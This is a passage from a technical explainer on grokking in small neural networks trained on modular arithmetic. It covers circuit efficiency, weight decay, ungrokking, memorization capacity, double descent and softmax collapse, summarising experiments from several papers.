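$$\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\delta^2} \sim \frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

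as K becomes large. Each nonzero weight adds at least δ² to the squared norm, and the information it carries is mainly in its position, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> K bits to specify. The minimum squared norm for a random table therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of entries.

This is a general reason for rules to take fewer resources to implement than long tables, but it doesn't establish the efficiency theory for the small transformers in these experiments. Those transformers don't repeat their layers, and the theorem describes only the best possible network, which training may not find. The theorem also requires only that the network give the right output, whereas efficiency concerns how much weight it takes to produce a large logit.

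Morwani and colleagues wrote down both a lookup table and a wave solution. For all the sums modulo 113, the table has about an eighth of the wave solution's margin at the same weight size. Both networks square their activations, so the margin grows with the cube of the weight size, and the table needs weights about twice as large to reach the same margin. This ratio happens to match the norms of 1 and 2 in the simulation, but Morwani and colleagues measured weight size differently, and their table may not resemble what training produces.

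### Measuring efficiency

Varma and colleagues tested the predictions on one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113. They wanted each network to have only one circuit, so that they could attribute the network's whole norm to it. For memorization, they trained on random answers. For generalization, they trained on large portions of the addition table and kept networks in which over 95% of the size of the logits came from waves of the form cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a + b − c)). They varied the weight decay to get networks with different norms.

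For each network, they recorded the correct logit, the parameter norm and the number of training examples. They then sorted the networks into six ranges of logit size and plotted norm against dataset size within each range. For memorizing networks the curves rose, so producing the same logit took a larger norm when there were more examples to memorize. For generalizing networks the curves were flat.

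Efficiency varied a great deal with the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights. It varied most among memorizing networks, and the best of these were more efficient than some generalizing ones. Across all the generalizing networks, a larger norm was not associated with a larger logit. Varma and colleagues found that relationship only when they compared networks with the same seed and dataset size but different weight decay.

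They speculate that many circuits carry out the same algorithm with different efficiency, and that the initial weights determine which one training finds. For modular addition, the circuits could differ in their key frequencies. Filan was surprised that such a simple task would allow so much variation. Varma replied that networks differ in how many frequencies they use and how strong each one is, and that training doesn't reliably find the most efficient circuit from every starting point.

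The choice of frequencies can greatly affect the loss, which depends on the margin between the correct logit and the largest incorrect one. With equal weights, the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 give a margin of about 2.4, while the frequencies 1 to 5 give a margin of only 0.085. The correct logit is 5 in both cases, so measuring it alone would miss this difference. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the correct logit is an imperfect measure for this reason.

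Random answers may also overstate how hard it is to memorize real sums. A network can store one answer for both a + b and b + a when the answers are real sums, but random answers for the two seldom match. Sharing answers this way helps only modestly when the training set is small. About 15% of the answers would be duplicates with 30% of the table, and nearly half would be with the whole table. The duplicates would make the memorizing curve less steep, but not flat.

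The flat efficiency curve for generalizing networks covers only large training sets, because it includes only networks that generalized almost perfectly. Constant efficiency on smaller sets is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one for a circuit that doesn't depend on which sums are in the training set.

Efficiency also changes within a single run. Varma and colleagues followed one transformer that had fitted its training data by step 200, when its norm was at its highest. Over the next 1,300 steps, both circuits' logits for the correct answer rose while the norm fell. Training was therefore making the network more efficient, possibly by removing weights that neither circuit needed. The test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, after the generalizing circuit's logit had overtaken the memorizing circuit's. The simulation leaves out the early improvement because it gives each circuit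 a fixed efficiency.

### Where the slow start comes from

The theory assumes, rather than derives, that the generalizing circuit develops slowly. The two subweights, which come from a 2022 blog post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris, represent parts that are useful only together. Storing the answer to 3 + 5 lowers a network's loss immediately, whatever else the network has stored. But waves in the embedding matrix do little until later layers can multiply them, and the products do little until the output weights can use them.

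Varma told Filan that a random network already contains most of what memorization requires and only has to learn the values to store. He considered it an open question why training strengthens the generalizing circuit while its parts are still weak. He found it most plausible that the random initial weights contain faint versions of the circuit that training could amplify.

Wang and colleagues' equations for the growth of each frequency have the same structure as the subweight model, with three factors instead of two. This structure explains why waves start slowly and then accelerate, but it doesn't show that they must develop more slowly than stored answers.

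The model helps explain why stronger weight decay shortens the delay. Once the memorizing circuit fits the training data, most of the loss gradient disappears. The remaining gradient is just large enough to balance weight decay on the memorizing circuit, and it also drives the growth of the generalizing circuit. When κ is below 2, halving the weight decay roughly halves this gradient and doubles the delay.

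The dependence measured in experiments is somewhat weaker. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained transformers on addition modulo 97 with ten random seeds per setting. The networks took an average of 12,700 steps to generalize with a weight decay of 0.1 and 2,100 steps with a weight decay of 1, so a tenfold increase made generalization about six times faster. With a weight decay of 2, only three of the ten networks generalized, and with a weight decay of 5, none did. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to 297 perceptrons that generalized on modular addition or division. In that formula, a tenfold increase in weight decay shortens the time to generalization about 4.4-fold.

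### Later derivations and tests

Two mathematical analyses from 2025 derive a similar sequence without dividing the network into circuits. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) studies training in the limit of very small weight decay λ. The weights first move quickly to a solution that fits the data, as they would without weight decay. After a time of order 1/λ, they begin to drift slowly among solutions that fit the data, toward lower parameter norm.

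Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reaches the same conclusion for networks with a squared-error loss and illustrates it with a model with two weights. The model computes w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at −1 and 1 and quickly reach about 0 and 2, which fits the example but gives the wrong sum for most other pairs. The loss is then almost zero for any two weights that add to 2, so weight decay alone determines how the weights change next. They move slowly to 1 and 1, which halves the squared norm from 4 to 2 and gives correct sums for all numbers.

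If the rule in the same example had been "double the second number", the training example would have been identical, but weight decay would have led the model away from the correct weights, 0 and 2. A drift towards smaller weights improves generalization only if the rule needs smaller weights than the alternatives do. The theory of Varma and colleagues adds this condition.

Musat found that in small networks trained on modular addition, weight updates aligned most closely with the direction that reduces the wethe weight norm during grokking. The proofs don't directly cover cross-entropy loss, though. Without weight decay, a network that fits its data perfectly can keep lowering that loss by growing its weights, so the weights never settle at a first solution from which they could drift.

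*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) derives both the memorizing and generalizing solutions. Both are optima of a single function whose shape depends on the training data, and the two kinds can coexist when the amount of data is intermediate. The learning rate affected which kind training found, which efficiency alone wouldn't predict. With 3,225 training sums modulo 127, networks learned waves, which generalize, at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized at 0.005.

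In measurements from 2026, the weight norm usually fell as networks went from memorizing to generalizing. In all 14 runs that Kataria tracked, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization, with a median of 42% of its earlier value. For addition modulo 113, Truong and colleagues found an average squared norm of 3,645 when the network had just fitted its training data and 390 after it generalized, which means the norm itself fell by a factor of about 3.

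These figures compare networks at different stages of training without holding their logits equal, so they don't measure efficiency. The norm at memorization also depends on how long weight decay has been acting. Truong and colleagues found that this norm fell as the modulus rose from 53 to 127, although a larger table contains more answers to store. The networks took about four times as long to fit the larger table, so weight decay had more time to shrink their weights first. Varma and colleagues tested efficiency more directly by comparing norms at similar logits.

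*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that a falling norm could also be a result of generalization instead of its cause. When the weights were periodically rescaled to keep the norm roughly constant, the networks still generalized quickly and reliably. The paper concludes that the effective learning rate, meaning the size of the updates relative to the weights, matters more than the norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalized without weight decay while their norms grew.

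These results show that a network can generalize without shrinking its weights, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that efficiency determines which circuit the network uses. Even when the total weight norm is fixed, a network can lower its loss by shifting weight to the more efficient circuit, which produces larger logits for the same norm.

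## How do the amount of data and the size of the network decide which circuit wins?

The theory of circuit efficiency implies that a network should memorize when it has few training examples and generalize when it has many. Varma and colleagues looked for the dataset size at which this switch happens. Later experiments also varied the size of the network and suggest that how quickly a network learns each solution matters too.

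### The critical dataset size

For a given logit, the memorizing circuit's norm, P<sub>M</sub>, rises with the number of training examples, D, while the generalizing circuit's norm, P<sub>G</sub>, stays the same. At the critical dataset size, D<sub>crit</sub>, they are equal:

$$P_M(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_G.$$

Weight decay favors the algorithm when the training set is larger than D<sub>crit</sub> and the table when it is smaller. Varma and colleagues point out that a task with few possible inputs may not have enough examples to reach D<sub>crit</sub>. This might be why Power and colleagues' network never generalized on x³ + xy² + y, although it would also have failed to generalize if the rule took too long to learn.

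A simple case shows how the balance shifts. Suppose every stored answer adds the same amount to the squared norm, so that P<sub>M</sub>² is proportional to D. For κ below 2, the earlier formula for dividing strength between the circuits then becomes

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{D}{D_{\text{crit}}}\right)^{\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

With κ = 1.2, the value in the simulation, the algorithm is 0.35 times as strong as the table at half of D<sub>crit</sub> and 2.8 times as strong at twice D<sub>crit</sub>. The strengths change gradually, but the answer to an unseen sum changes from wrong to right as soon as the right logit exceeds the wrong one. Test accuracy should therefore rise steeply around D<sub>crit</sub>.

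### Ungrokking

If D<sub>crit</sub> exists, a network that has generalized should be able to go back to memorizing if it is trained further on few enough examples. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 and then continued training them on a small subset. The networks already answered every sum in the subset correctly. But a table of so few answers can produce the same logits with smaller weights than the algorithm needs, so weight decay should gradually replace the algorithm with the table.

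When the subset was small enough, the networks lost the rule, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The change from high to low test accuracy was sharp as the subset shrank. Varma and colleagues named this ungrokking. It is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill during further training, usually on new examples. Here the researchers only removed examples.

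Near the threshold, some networks ended at an intermediate test accuracy. In 70 runs with 390 to 1,494 examples, some networks with 800 to 1,000 examples ended at about 70%. Those examples make up 6% to 8% of the table, so a network that has already learned the rule can keep much of it with very little data. Varma and colleagues also found ungrokking on many of the nine other tasks they tested, including other modular operations and the composition of permutations.

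### Semi-grokking

In theory, a new network trained near D<sub>crit</sub> could end up with either a single dominant circuit or a mixture, depending on κ. A mixture should produce semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late but stops at a middling level.

Semi-grokking is hard to observe because generalization takes extremely long on small datasets and D<sub>crit</sub> varies with the random seed, since some seeds lead to more efficient circuits than others. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training. One of the paper's examples finished at 83% test accuracy.

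Semi-grokking occurred in six of 200 runs, but it may not have been the final state of those networks. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that networks develop a series of generalizing circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last, and that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully with more time.

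The two experiments also give different thresholds. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that had already learned the rule ended at that level with half as many. The ungrokking networks also reached a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch on the same amount of data, so training from scratch evidently hadn't found the best available solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that D<sub>crit</sub> is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds. Ungrokking is probably the better test of efficiency, since the network doesn't have to discover the algorithm first.

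### Does weight decay move the threshold?

The equation for D<sub>crit</sub> doesn't contain λ, the strength of weight decay. When two circuits give the same logits, doubling λ doubles the penalty on both, so the same circuit still has the smaller penalty. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the threshold for ungrokking would be the same at any positive weight decay. The curves for different strengths almost coincided on modular addition and on most, but not all, of the other tasks.

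The label-noise experiments of Doshi and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their networks generalized from a smaller share of the table as weight decay increased. Part of that comparison is between networks with and without weight decay, and the theory doesn't cover that case, but several other differences could matter too.

Training time may explain why the results differ. Doshi and colleagues trained their perceptrons for only 2,000 steps, whereas the ungrokking runs on addition continued until accuracy settled. Stronger weight decay speeds up generalization, so more networks generalize before a fixed deadline even if D<sub>crit</sub> is unchanged. Truong and colleagues found that increasing weight decay tenfold sped up generalization about sixfold. Power and colleagues found that generalization took 40% to 50% longer for each percentage point of the table they removed from the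 training data. If both figures applied to the same network, ten times the weight decay would offset the loss of about five percentage points of the table.

The loss function is a less likely explanation. The main label-noise experiments used squared error, while the efficiency theory concerns cross-entropy. But when Doshi and colleagues switched to cross-entropy, the results became more sensitive to weight decay. Networks ignored the wrong answers only within a narrow range of weight decay values, and beyond that range they learned neither the rule nor the training data.

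Architecture alone doesn't explain the difference either. One-layer transformers and three-layer perceptrons also generalized more readily with stronger weight decay, although Doshi and colleagues trained the transformers for only 3,000 steps and the perceptrons for only 5,000, and used squared error for both.

The wrong labels themselves change the problem. The argument that λ cancels requires two circuits that give the same answers, but only memorization can supply a wrong one. Suppose storing a wrong answer lowers the loss on that example by ℓ and adds Δ to the squared norm. Storing it is worthwhile only if

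$$\frac{\ell}{D} > \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta,$$

and here λ does matter. Stronger weight decay makes some wrong answers too expensive to store, which also reduces their interference with unseen sums.

Liu and Lu provide evidence that longer training doesn't remove this effect. They trained with cross-entropy for 200,000 epochs, and stronger weight decay still increased the size a network needed to fit all its wrong labels. Short training and wrong labels together probably account for most of the disagreement. One could test this directly by starting from networks that already generalize, adding label noise, and training until accuracy stops changing.

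### How much can a network memorize?

A network can memorize a table of answers only if it is large enough to store it. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured this limit in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* by training one-layer transformers on random answers to all 12,769 sums modulo 113, using the same answer for a + b and b + a to match real sums. Larger networks memorized more answers, and the number for each size varied little between random seeds.

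Song and Ye, in *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, an earlier version of *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), asked whether grokking begins as soon as a network can hold its training set. They measured storage in bits. If there are V possible answers and the network assigns probability q<sub>i</sub> to the correct answer for example i, it has stored

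$$\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\log_2 V + \log_2 q_i\right)$$

bits. Guessing uniformly gives zero, and certainty about every answer gives the maximum, D log<sub>2</sub> V.

Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of six widths on 1,000 to 9,300 random examples and recorded the most information that networks of each width stored. This maximum rose by about 0.785 bits per additional parameter. The figure describes what the networks stored under one training method, which included weight decay and dropout, and is not a limit on what the architecture could hold.

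They used this figure to estimate how large a network must be to memorize modular division. For p = 113, there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible divisions, excluding division by zero. Half of them are used for training, which gives 6,328 examples. Each answer is one of 115 symbols (the 113 numbers and two signs), so it takes log<sub>2</sub> 115, or about 6.85 bits, to store. The whole training set therefore takes about 43,300 bits, and dividing by 0.785 bits per parameter gives about 55,000 parameters.

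The smallest networks that were nearly perfect on both training and test data were slightly below this size. They can't have relied on a full table, so they must have learned something more compact.

### Four zones

Huang and colleagues combined memorization capacity with the critical dataset size. They trained one-layer transformers on 2,000 to 4,000 sums modulo 113 and varied the hidden size, the length of the vectors passed between layers. Networks needed about 3,000 examples to generalize almost perfectly with a hidden size of 64, and about 4,000 with a hidden size of 32.

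As the network grows, then, its capacity rises and the number of examples it needs to generalize falls. On a graph of dataset size against network size, these two curves cross and mark out four zones:

| Zone | Amount of training data | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the network can memorize | Memorizes part of the data, then partly generalizes | Hidden size 8, 3,000 examples |
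| Memorization | Within capacity, below D<sub>crit</sub> | Fits the data and never generalizes | Hidden size 32, 2,600 examples |
| Semi-grokking | Close to D<sub>crit</sub> | Generalizes late and only partly | Hidden size 32, 3,000 examples |
| Grokking | Within capacity, above D<sub>crit</sub> | Fits the data, then generalizes fully | Hidden size 64, 3,000 examples |

Huang and colleagues call the second zone "ungrokking", but their networks there had never generalized, so "memorization" is clearer.

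Test accuracy rises late in both progression and grokking, but for different reasons. In progression, the network can't store all its training answers, so learning the rule lowers the training loss. Training accuracy, test accuracy and the parameter norm then rise together. Progression occurred with only some random seeds. In grokking, the network already fits the training data, and its parameter norm falls as it moves to the more efficient circuit.

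The experiments don't establish that efficiency explains why the threshold shifts in larger networks. Huang and colleagues located D<sub>crit</sub> from the final test accuracy of networks trained from scratch, without comparing the norms of the two circuits. The threshold may shift instead because larger networks find the rule sooner when data are scarce. The boundaries of the semi-grokking zone are also uncertain, because the accuracies are averages over 11 seeds. An intermediate average can come from networks that all generalize partly or from some that generalize fully and others that fail completely.

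### Double descent

The four zones also suggest an explanation for double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises, and then falls again as networks get larger. The rise usually occurs near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a network can fit all its training data.

Huang and colleagues propose that this happens when the dataset is smaller than the size at which their two curves cross. Very small networks are in the progression zone, where a larger network learns more of the rule. Somewhat larger ones can hold the whole training set, so they memorize it. Still larger ones semi-grok, and the largest grok. When the dataset is larger than the crossing point, networks go directly from progression to grokking as they grow, and test accuracy should keep rising.

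They tested this with 15 hidden sizes from 4 to 100:

| Training examples | Test accuracy as hidden size increases |
|---|---|
| 2,600 | Rises, drops to zero at sizes 24 to 40, then partly recovers |
| 3,000 | Rises, dips at sizes 28 to 36, then rises again |
| 4,000 | Rises throughout |
| 5,000 | Rises throughout |

A harder rule should raise D<sub>crit</sub> and deepen the dip. When Huang and colleagues replaced a + b with (a + b)², test accuracy with 3,000 examples fell to zero at hidden size 24, which it had not done for ordinary addition. The harder rule may only partly explain the deeper dip. Squares modulo 113 take only 57 values, so each answer contains about one bit less information and may be easier to memorize, although Huang and colleagues assumed that the new task was not. Easier memorization would also raise D<sub>crit</sub>.

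Liu and Lu found double descent on several arithmetic tasks when the training set included wrong labels. This held with 40% to 60% of the table in training and with three training methods. The cause may be somewhat different when labels are wrong. A network just large enough to fit the wrong labels must use much of its capacity on them, while a larger one has room for both the wrong labels and the rule.

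Larger networks don't always generalize better. Doshi and colleagues compared networks of 500 and 5,000 neurons. With ReLU, the wider networks generalized much better, but with squared activations they generalized slightly worse, which the researchers attributed to the wider network's greater capacity to memorize.

### Learning a rule alongside a table

In ordinary grokking, the network can discard its stored answers once it has learned the rule. Huang and colleagues prevented this by adding a second task that had no rule. They mixed 3,000 correct modular sums with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions that had random answers. The plus or minus sign indicated the task.

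The random subtractions kept smaller networks from learning to add. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times as large as those that learned addition alone. Huang and colleagues compare this to emergent abilities in language models, which are absent in small models and appear in large ones. They suggest that a network needs far more capacity than memorization requires before parameters are available for the rule.

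A lack of storage is unlikely to be the reason. Storing 6,000 random answers and all 3,000 sums takes about 61,000 bits, which would need about 78,000 parameters at the rate Song and Ye measured. A one-layer transformer with a hidden size of 64 already has tens of thousands of parameters, so a model 1,570 times larger has far more than it needs. Doubling the number of random answers also had little effect on the network size at which addition appeared.

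Interference between the tasks fits these results better, and a second experiment supports this. Huang and colleagues divided each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that contains its ReLU units, into two sections. One section processed only the sums and the other only the random subtractions. Considerably smaller networks then learned addition, even though the split added no capacity. The tasks still shared the embeddings and attention, so they weren't completely separate.

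The factor of 1,570 is probably specific to this set-up. The tested networks ranged from one layer to eight, so depth changed along with width, and the reported accuracies are the best of only three runs. Having to memorize some answers permanently also doesn't always suppress a rule so strongly. Doshi and colleagues trained perceptrons with only 500 neurons that learned addition while storing about 1,650 wrong answers.

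### A race between memorizing and generalizing

Capacity doesn't predict when grokking begins. Song and Ye found that networks somewhat above the minimum size for memorization still generalized without first fitting their training data. They explain this by the time each solution takes to learn, and they measured the two times separately:

- The memorization time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random answers containing as much information as the real training set.
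- The generalization time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions.

They trained two-layer transformers on half of the division table for ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, usually with ten seeds for each size. Let f be the share of the network's estimated capacity that the training set would fill. For p = 113, f is about 55,000/N, where N is the number of parameters. The measured times, in epochs, roughly followed

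$$T_{\text{mem}} = 2.94\,e^{15.5f}, \qquad T_{\text{gen}} = 8.02\times10^{8}\;p^{-0.452}\,N^{-1.11}.$$

For p = 113, these formulas give:

| Parameters | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 870 | 170 |
| 200,000 | 210 | 125 |
| 250,000 | 90 | 100 |

Memorization is very slow when the table would take up much of the network's capacity, so a small network learns the rule before it memorizes the table. Larger networks do both faster, but memorization speeds up much more. The two take equally long at about 240,000 parameters, over four times the size needed to hold the table.

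Across the ten moduli, the measured crossing predicted well which tasks required larger networks for grokking, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing predicted, and about 60% smaller for modular addition, so the formulas would need adjusting for each task and training method. The test is not fully independent, because the generalization time and the delay come from the same training runs.

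Song and Ye count any delay of at least one epoch as grokking, as long as it occurs with every seed. For p = 113, a network with about 138,000 parameters met this broad definition, but its shortest delay was two epochs. The experiments therefore explain which solution comes first better than they explain the very long delays in the original work on grokking.

### A modulus too large for grokking

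With half the table in training, a larger modulus p means many more answers to memorize, but the two formulas, extended to larger tables, predict that generalization takes slightly fewer epochs. They also predict that a larger network memorizes faster, down to a floor of about three epochs, while its generalization time keeps falling. Memorization can therefore be faster than generalization only within a limited range of network sizes. This range is predicted to shrink as p grows and disappear at p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193).

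Beyond that point, Song and Ye predict that no network of any size will grok consistently. Such networks can still learn division, but they don't reliably fit the training data first. The experiments supported the general trend. At p = 193, 197 and 199, no tested size had a delay with all ten seeds, though one size at p = 197 had delays of one or two epochs in eight of ten runs. The cutoff was inexact, since five networks at p = 173, 181 and 191 had a delay with all ten seeds.

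The formulas describe how the range narrows better than they predict where it ends. When Song and Ye measured both times directly, the curves still crossed at all six tested moduli from 173 to 197, where the formulas predict no crossing. At p = 197, the curves crossed only at about 12 million parameters, and that estimate was very uncertain.

As expected, training on less data produced consistent delays in smaller networks. At p = 197, these delays returned when Song and Ye trained on 40% of the table instead of 50%, starting at about 760,000 parameters. With 25%, they started at about 107,000. A smaller training set is quicker to memorize and makes the rule slower to learn, so memorization starts to come first at a smaller network size.

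### Efficiency and speed

Efficiency determines which circuit a network keeps if it trains for long enough under weight decay, while speed determines which circuit it learns first. Efficiency explains ungrokking, but speed can't, because those networks had already learned the rule. Speed explains why a small network can generalize without a delay, even when it would end up in the same state as a larger network that groks.

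If both accounts are right, there are four cases:

| | Rule is faster to learn | Table is faster to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule is more efficient** | Generalizes without delay | Groks |
| **Table is more efficient** | Generalizes, then memorizes | Memorizes throughout |

If a network trained from scratch for a limited time has only memorized by the end, it may have too few examples for the rule to be more efficient than memorizing, or it may need more time. This ambiguity affects the boundaries that Huang and colleagues drew, and it is why continuing to train a network that already generalizes is useful.

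In the lower-left case, the network would ungrok without any change in the training data. This may be rare, because the lookup table is more efficient only when there are few examples, which is also when the rule takes longest to learn.

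## Is weight decay necessary, and do other explanations fit the evidence better?

Weight decay is not necessary for grokking. Some networks generalize long after fitting their training data even though nothing in training penalizes large weights. These cases are the main objection to the efficiency theory, which relies on weight decay to weaken the memorizing circuit and strengthen the generalizing one.

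Some of the alternatives compete with the efficiency theory because they give a different reason why training favors the rule. Others are compatible with it and explain why the rule is slow to learn, which the efficiency theory assumes without explaining.

### Conflicting reports

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer perceptron with plain gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no weight decay. The network generalized late, and its parameter norm rose during training. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer ReLU perceptron with a cross-entropy loss. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the network fitted the training data within a million steps and generalized after about ten million. It also generalized without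 weight decay, but extremely slowly.

Other networks never got there. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained perceptrons with two hidden layers and cross-entropy. Without weight decay, these stayed at chance on unseen sums when the training set was small. When it was larger, test accuracy began to rise and then stopped. The results without weight decay were:

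| Source | Hidden layers | Loss | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 1 | Squared error | 90% of sums modulo 23 | Generalizes late |
| Lyu and colleagues | 1 | Cross-entropy | 40% of sums modulo 97 | Generalizes extremely late |
| Prieto and colleagues | 2 | Cross-entropy | 40% of sums modulo 113 | Stays at chance |
| Prieto and colleagues | 2 | Cross-entropy | Larger shares of the same table | Starts to generalize, then stops |

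The loss function seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. Prieto and colleagues found that even with squared error, networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalize without regularization. The amount of data also differs between the rows, and Kumar's network trained on nearly the whole table.

*When Data Falls Short* presents its networks, which generalized without weight decay while their norms grew, as a direct counterexample to the efficiency theory. But a network can become more efficient while its norm grows. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, scaling up all the weights together makes the logits grow with the square of the norm. Suppose such a network's norm grows from 10 to 20 while its margin grows from 5 to 40. Doubling the original weights would have raised the margin only to 20, so the later network is twice as efficient. To refute the theory,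 researchers would have to compare the two circuits' norms at equal logits.

The same objection applies to results that seem to support the theory. Truong and colleagues derive the length of the delay from the fall in norm between memorization and generalization. On sparse parity, they found that the squared norm rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.0 and that there was no grokking, as their formula predicts. But Prieto and colleagues, using a modified loss, obtained grokking on sparse parity without weight decay while the norm increased, so grokking does not require a falling norm even on that task.

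### Gradient descent's own preference

Varma and colleagues accept that generalization without weight decay makes their explanation "incomplete", but not wrong. They suggest that gradient descent is already biased toward the generalizing circuit, and that weight decay adds to this bias. If the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two effects, grokking should slow down as weight decay gets weaker, but not always disappear when weight decay is zero.

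Such a preference has a mathematical basis. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, gradient descent on a loss like cross-entropy keeps increasing the margin. Earlier theorems, which Lyu and colleagues build on, show that in a broad class of networks the weights grow larger and their direction gradually approaches one that satisfies the mathematical conditions for the largest margin at a given norm. This is very nearly a preference for efficiency, with the margin in place of the correct logit, and it requires no weight decay.

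Without weight decay, generalization can take a very long time. Even for a simple linear classifier, the distance from the best solution shrinks only like (ln ln t)/ln t, where t is the training time. In Lyu and colleagues' run without weight decay, test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% as t, the sum of the learning rates over all steps, went from 10<sup>100</sup> to 10<sup>10,000</sup>. They could reach such values only by dividing the learning rate by the loss, so that the steps grew as the loss shrank.

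This preference is therefore in the direction that Varma and colleagues' explanation requires, but it seems much too weak to explain how networks generalize without weight decay in an ordinary training run. It also doesn't apply to squared error, which sets fixed targets for the outputs, so increasing the margin indefinitely doesn't reduce the loss.

### When the softmax runs out of digits

Prieto and colleagues traced many of the failures without weight decay to a rounding error they call softmax collapse. To compute the cross-entropy loss, a computer adds up the exponentials of all the logits. If the correct logit is far above the others, their exponentials are too small to change the rounded sum. The computed probability of the correct answer is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the correct logit no longer receives a gradient.

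In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. A wrong answer therefore drops out of the softmax sum once its logit is about 16 below the correct one, compared with about 7 in 16-bit arithmetic and 36 in 64-bit arithmetic. This helps reconcile the conflicting reports. Late in training, cross-entropy falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so the margin would be around 230 at t = 10<sup>100</sup>. With an ordinary softmax calculation, training would stop long before the slow bias toward large margins had much effect.

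*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (November 2026) distinguishes this failure from a related one, calling the two absorption and underflow. In absorption, the small exponentials still exist but vanish when the computer adds them to a much larger number. In underflow, they are too small for the computer to store. After absorption, a wrong logit can still receive a gradient that pushes it down, because the computer calculates the gradient from that logit's own exponential. Underflow removes this gradient as well.

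Prieto and colleagues tested whether collapse causes the failure. They counted the training examples affected at each epoch and found that test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began. Switching the softmax from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic delayed both the collapse and the plateau in accuracy, and 16-bit arithmetic made both happen sooner. Artificially setting the gradients for the correct answers to zero stopped generalization in much the same way.

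They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that changes more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0\\ 1/(1-x) & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with s, which grows much more slowly. At a logit of 20, the exponential is about 485 million, while s is only 21. Perceptrons trained with StableMax on 40% of the table modulo 113 grokked without regularization, in the same setting where ordinary softmax had left them at chance. Their norms grew substantially. This is the best evidence that weight decay is unnecessary even with cross-entropy and more than one hidden layer.

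StableMax prevents the collapse but not the delay. Prieto and colleagues trace the delay to the direction of the updates, which mostly scaled up the weights, and with them the logits, once the networks had fitted their training data. This scaling lowers the loss without changing the networks' answers. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the direction that scales up the weights reached 0.9, where 1 is perfect alignment.

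To remove this part of the update, they subtracted from the gradient whatever pointed along the current weights:

$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \frac{\theta\cdot\nabla L}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta.$$

A one-layer transformer trained this way on subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. Weight decay has a similar effect because it pulls the weights back along the same line. It takes longer because scaling up the logits at first lowers the loss more than it raises the penalty, so the network keeps scaling them up until the two balance.

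This explains why training stalls, but not why the network moves to the rule once training can continue. The efficiency theory still offers a possible explanation for that move, since efficiency can favor the rule even when the norm stays fixed.

Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and useless scaling, whereas Varma and colleagues argue that it selects between circuits. An ungrokking experiment could decide between these accounts. Researchers could take a transformer that has generalized and continue training it on a few hundred sums without weight decay, using StableMax or the corrected gradient. The network already answers those sums correctly, so preventing numerical failure would not by itself make it forget the rule. If it still returned to memorization, at about the same dataset size as with weight decay, training would be favoring efficient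 circuits even without the penalty.

### From fixed features to learned ones

None of this explains why Kumar's network, which used squared error, was slow to generalize. Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to how a network learns at first. If its outputs are very sensitive to its weights, it can fit the training data by changing each weight only slightly. Its internal features then stay almost as they were at the random start, and for weights θ near the starting weights θ₀, the network behaves like a linear model:

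$$f(\theta,x) \approx f(\theta_0,x) + \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

In "lazy" training, a network fits the data while its features barely change, whereas in "rich" training the features change substantially. One proposed explanation of grokking is that the network first fits the data lazily and only later learns features that generalize.

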